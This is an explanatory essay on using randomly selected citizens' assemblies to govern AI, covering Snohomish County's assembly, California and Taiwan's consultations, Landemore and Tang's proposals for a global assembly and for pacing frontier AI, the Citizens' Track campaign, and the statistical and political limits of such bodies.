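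Organisers of a civic assembly select its members by lot. Civic Genius, the non-profit that ran the assembly on AI in Snohomish County, posted 15,000 letters to random addresses and aimed for a group of 40 that would reflect the county's population. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* reports that the county council had already passed a resolution supporting the process and agreeing to receive the results.

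Members met over three weekends. They began with the values they shared, heard from experts and then compared policies, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County is Showing us What Civics Looks Like*. The experts covered the technology, its uses in government, privacy, ethics and the environment, and members discussed what they heard in small groups. Together they spent more than 1,000 hours, or about 25 hours each, and so gave the subject far more thought than people give a telephone poll.

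Finally, members vote on recommendations and the authority replies. The assembly approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. Members wanted regular independent checks for errors and bias, small trials before any wider use, staff training, and a continuing role for residents in major decisions (Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*). They presented their report on 8 July. Council members said they would take the proposals seriously and consider making them law (KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*, 2026), but the county can still reject all 35.

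### Who is missing from a group of forty

Random selection gives everyone an equal chance, but a small group can easily miss a minority. Suppose 3 percent of the population is deaf. Each random pick has a 97 percent chance of being someone who isn't, so the chance that 40 picks include no deaf person at all is

0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30

With 100 people, the chance falls to about 5 percent. New America says that the Snohomish assembly had 40 members, while Cascade PBS counted 29, so the table includes both sizes:

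| Group's share of the population | Chance of being absent from 29 people | From 40 people | From 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 67% | 37% |
| 3% | 41% | 30% | 5% |
| 5% | 23% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 5% | 1.5% | less than 0.1% |

Real populations contain many small groups. If ten separate groups each make up 3 percent of a county, a purely random sample of 40 residents has a 98 percent chance of missing at least one.

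Organisers therefore use stratified selection. They divide the volunteers by traits such as age, sex, education and neighbourhood, then draw lots within limits that make the final group match the census. If 3 percent of the population is deaf, a proportional group of 40 would include 1.2 deaf people, so a quota would guarantee one seat for a deaf person. This would cut the chance of having no deaf member from 30 percent to zero, as long as a deaf person had volunteered.

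Quotas work only for traits on the organisers' list, and an assembly of 40 can't satisfy many quotas at once. One deaf member also can't speak for every deaf resident. Quotas can supply enough people without degrees, but those who answer the invitation letter may still be unusually curious about AI or unusually free at weekends. An assembly can partly correct for this by setting quotas for opinions, as Climate Assembly UK did in 2020 when it matched its members to the public on how worried they were about climate change. An assembly on superintelligence would need a similar quota, because people who already fear it have the most reason to volunteer.

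California's exercise was more exposed to this problem. In May 2026 the state used a website, Engaged California, to ask all residents for their views on AI and work, and planned live discussions among a smaller group that would reflect the state's workforce (California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026)). The state said it would choose this group by lottery from people who had taken part online and asked to continue (California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*), which excluded anyone who had not used the website.

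Representing the whole world is even harder. The first global citizens' assembly, on climate, had 100 members from 49 countries who spoke 39 languages (i4Policy's *Global Assembly*). Even with that range, about three-quarters of the world's countries had no member.

### Landemore and Tang's plan for a global assembly

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, is probably the best-known advocate of using technology to consult the public. In a 2023 Fortune article, Tang, Landemore and Andrew Sorota recommended governing AI through randomly selected citizens and pointed to Taiwan's experience with Polis, software used to find statements that people who otherwise disagree can all support. They wrote that Taiwan had used digital consultation on hundreds of divisive issues, including how to regulate Uber.

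Taiwan has also applied this approach to AI. In March 2024 Tang's ministry texted invitations to random phone numbers, and about 450 recipients met online to discuss scam advertisements that used AI to imitate celebrities. A law passed that July required large platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements, one of the measures participants had supported.

Landemore's August 2026 essay applies these ideas to the whole world. It begins with a statement in which more than 200 economists and AI researchers said that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to steer AI. Landemore objects that the public appears in the statement only as a beneficiary. She also criticises *AI 2027* for treating people as a population that elites have to protect.

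Landemore would ideally hold assemblies in as many countries as possible, but fears there may be no time. She therefore wants AI companies to start by having their chatbots ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should do for them, "if anything", what it should never do, and who should govern it. AI would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months. People would then correct the draft in online discussions, and local and national assemblies, ideally with referendums, would lead to a global assembly that could approve or replace it. The result would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments damage their reputations by ignoring.

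Landemore acknowledges that chatbot users don't represent humanity. The models summarising their answers may also distort them, since *The Economist* found that some models are more secular or more individualist than any society. She proposes that the slower stages correct the fast one's mistakes. But the companies, whose power is at issue, would run the first stage, both asking the question and summarising the answers. If time really is short, the draft from that stage may be the only one people get.

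The following month, Landemore and Tang proposed using an assembly to set the pace of AI development. On 12 September, Amodei had called for slower improvement of the most advanced models, and Altman and Musk had quickly agreed. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that the companies still can't stop, because each fears its rivals, and America and China fear each other. They compare this to a stag hunt, a story from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he expects the others to leave.

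Some invented payoffs show how this differs from an ordinary race. They are what one country gains:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We slow down | 4 | 0 |
| We race | 3 | 2 |

If the rival slows down with probability q, slowing down is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Slowing down is therefore better whenever q is above two-thirds. Each side needs good evidence that the other is keeping its word, but neither needs a world government to force it to slow down.

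If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because the leader could dominate the world, then the expected value of racing is 2 + 3q. That is more than the 4q from slowing down, however trustworthy the rival is, so no amount of reassurance will help. Landemore and Tang's argument therefore depends on governments believing that a lead in AI is worth less than a shared slowdown. They think it is, because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. People who accept Bostrom's premise that one project can gain a decisive advantage, and who trust themselves to control what they build, will value racing alone at 5.

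Landemore and Tang say that reassurance takes both verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. But Landemore and Tang think these evaluators can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government, because the companies engage them and set the limits they judge by. They want an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

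Such an assembly could set the limits itself, or say publicly whether it believed the evaluators. It could not detect a secret training run, so inspectors would still have to do that. Its independence would also be hard to ensure, because the organisers would need Beijing's permission to recruit people in China, and American officials would have reason to doubt that those members could speak freely.

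### The Citizens' Track

The Citizens' Track on AI Governance is a campaign by civil-society organisations to give the public a regular place in international talks. Despite its name, it is not part of the United Nations. According to the campaign's website, Connected by Data, a British non-profit, is its temporary secretariat. Its supporters are organisations that signed up, rather than citizens chosen by lot, and include the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, Ugandan Women in AI and India's Digital Empowerment Foundation.

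The campaign wants influence over the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the United Nations (2026) describes as a place for governments to discuss cooperation and share what has worked. More than 3,000 people attended the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, including delegations from 163 countries, and the next is due in New York in May 2027 (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*). Far more countries sent delegations than have joined most AI agreements, though a government delegation doesn't necessarily represent its public's views.

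In *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (May 2026), Davies asked the UN to establish a mandate for public participation at later sessions and proposed that citizens help monitor whether governments keep their commitments. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, a white paper by Davies and three colleagues, calls for "docking points", where power-holders have to hear and consider what assemblies around the world have concluded. Docking points could include a chance to shape the agenda beforehand or a slot in the main programme.

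The campaign has made modest progress. In March the Swiss foreign ministry helped host its opening workshop (Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026)). The campaign launched publicly at a roundtable in Geneva in July, alongside the UN meeting, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies. The UN had not given the campaign any power to make governments reply, and the UN dialogue has little power to give. The Global Network Initiative complains in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the event has no clear way to turn discussion into action, and that it largely ignored AI in war and domestic surveillance.

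Other global plans have also moved slowly. A coalition launched at the Paris AI summit aims to consult more than 10,000 citizens in over 100 countries, and has held a trial with 70 students (Missions Publiques, *A Coalition for Inclusive AI*). In May 2026, Davies still described the full consultation as a plan. A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly exists, but its founders chose to begin with climate (Patel and Wilson, *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, 2025).

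### What can go wrong

Whoever sets an assembly's question can bring the old framing back. Snohomish residents considered how their county should use AI, and because the question was about efficiency, it would have been awkward to answer "hardly at all". If the organisers had asked how to make superintelligence safe, members would have been just as unlikely to ask whether anyone should build it. People who fear extinction worry instead that assemblies will overlook the risk. *World Citizen Assembly about AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that AI safety wouldn't come up in most countries' assemblies unless somebody put it on the agenda, and that a global assembly that skipped it could settle the matter wrongly for years.

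Organisers can reduce this problem by letting members change the question and call their own witnesses. Participants in Anthropic's experiment could add proposals, and the disability principle shows that this can broaden a list. But they couldn't change the topic from how a chatbot should behave to whether to build it. A better test would be to give several randomly chosen groups different questions and witnesses, and measure how much their recommendations differed.

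Assemblies are also slow compared with AI companies, which can release several new models in a year. Boulder's first assembly, on neighbourhood planning, met on seven Saturdays between May and October and presented its recommendations in December, according to the City of Boulder. In Snohomish, about a year passed between the council's resolution and the final report.

Advocates have several replies to the concern that citizens' assemblies are too slow for AI, but most are arguments without evidence. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes using assemblies to decide what a society values and how much risk it will accept, but not to respond to a technical emergency. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* suggests that slowing decisions down is partly the aim, because it leaves time to consider safety. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* claims that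 panels can reconvene quickly enough to keep up with the technology, and mentions ten European panels with about 2,000 members in all. Those panels show that people from many countries can deliberate together, but not that they can do it as fast as AI develops.

The People's Panel on AI offers some evidence that public discussion can be quick. During the 2023 Bletchley summit, it brought together members of the public with no particular experience of AI governance. They watched the summit's webcasts, went to fringe events, questioned experts who had attended the summit, and wrote recommendations in four days. Davies, whose organisation helped to run the panel, says they added depth to the summit's discussions. An independent evaluation would be more convincing, and the panel's speed mattered little if nobody at the summit had to respond.

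Governments have a mixed record of listening to the public. Ireland held a referendum on abortion after its citizens' assembly recommended changing the law, and voters approved the change in 2018. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. The members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10. On AI, participants at a July 2026 meeting that the Global Network Initiative helped organise agreed that international bodies invite contributions without showing how these affect the outcome.

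An authority could promise in advance to answer each recommendation in public or to hold a vote on it. DemocracyNext went further in an October newsletter and wanted the European Union to give legal force to a global assembly on AI (DemocracyNext). In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that a handful of executives and officials now make the decisions without political accountability. This lack of accountability is a good reason to demand a formal reply from them, but it is also why they might refuse to give one.

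Finally, members may just repeat what the experts tell them. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites studies finding that most people poorly understand how AI works and rely on metaphors and cues from elites. An assembly would probably end up quite worried if it heard only from Yudkowsky and his allies, but probably not if it heard only from Narayanan and Kapoor.

But Fisher and Severini also argue that experts' disagreements about whether AGI will transform society are less technical than they look, because they depend on beliefs about history and how technology changes, which computer scientists aren't especially qualified to judge. If so, a historian would be as useful a witness as an engineer, and assembly members have less reason to defer to either. To test this argument, organisers would have to record members' opinions before and after they hear from experts, and compare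 groups that heard from different ones. An evaluation could start with Snohomish, where FIDE North America, a non-profit that promotes assemblies, agreed to study the process.

### Whether the public raised anything new

A few exercises did add something specialists had missed or undervalued. Anthropic's staff hadn't written a principle about meeting the needs of people with disabilities, and the company later adopted one. In 2025 England's Department for Education had teachers run classroom discussions about AI with more than 1,000 pupils over six weeks. Davies reports that the pupils stressed keeping their relationships with teachers, and that the government changed its standards for AI in schools as a result. He was describing his own organisation's project, but the case has both the outside concern and the policy change that critics hope for.

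Most of the other results would be familiar to anyone who works on AI policy. In California, participants most strongly supported holding companies responsible for the harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use (*Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026)). One participant wanted companies to "open up their black box", which researchers have wanted for years. Snohomish's recommendations resemble those in many guides to responsible AI.

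Familiar answers can still be useful because they can add legitimacy. A council may find it harder to dismiss a demand for independent checks from 40 residents, including people who had never thought about AI before, than the same demand from a campaign group. But such answers don't show that the public sees futures the experts don't.

None of these exercises added a new outcome to the debate about superintelligence, and none had much chance to, because the organisers asked about chatbots, schools, jobs and county services. Even the People's Panel, which came closest to the subject, followed an agenda that governments and companies had already agreed. Landemore's question, which includes the words "if anything", would at least let people answer that they don't want the technology, but no company has yet offered to ask it.
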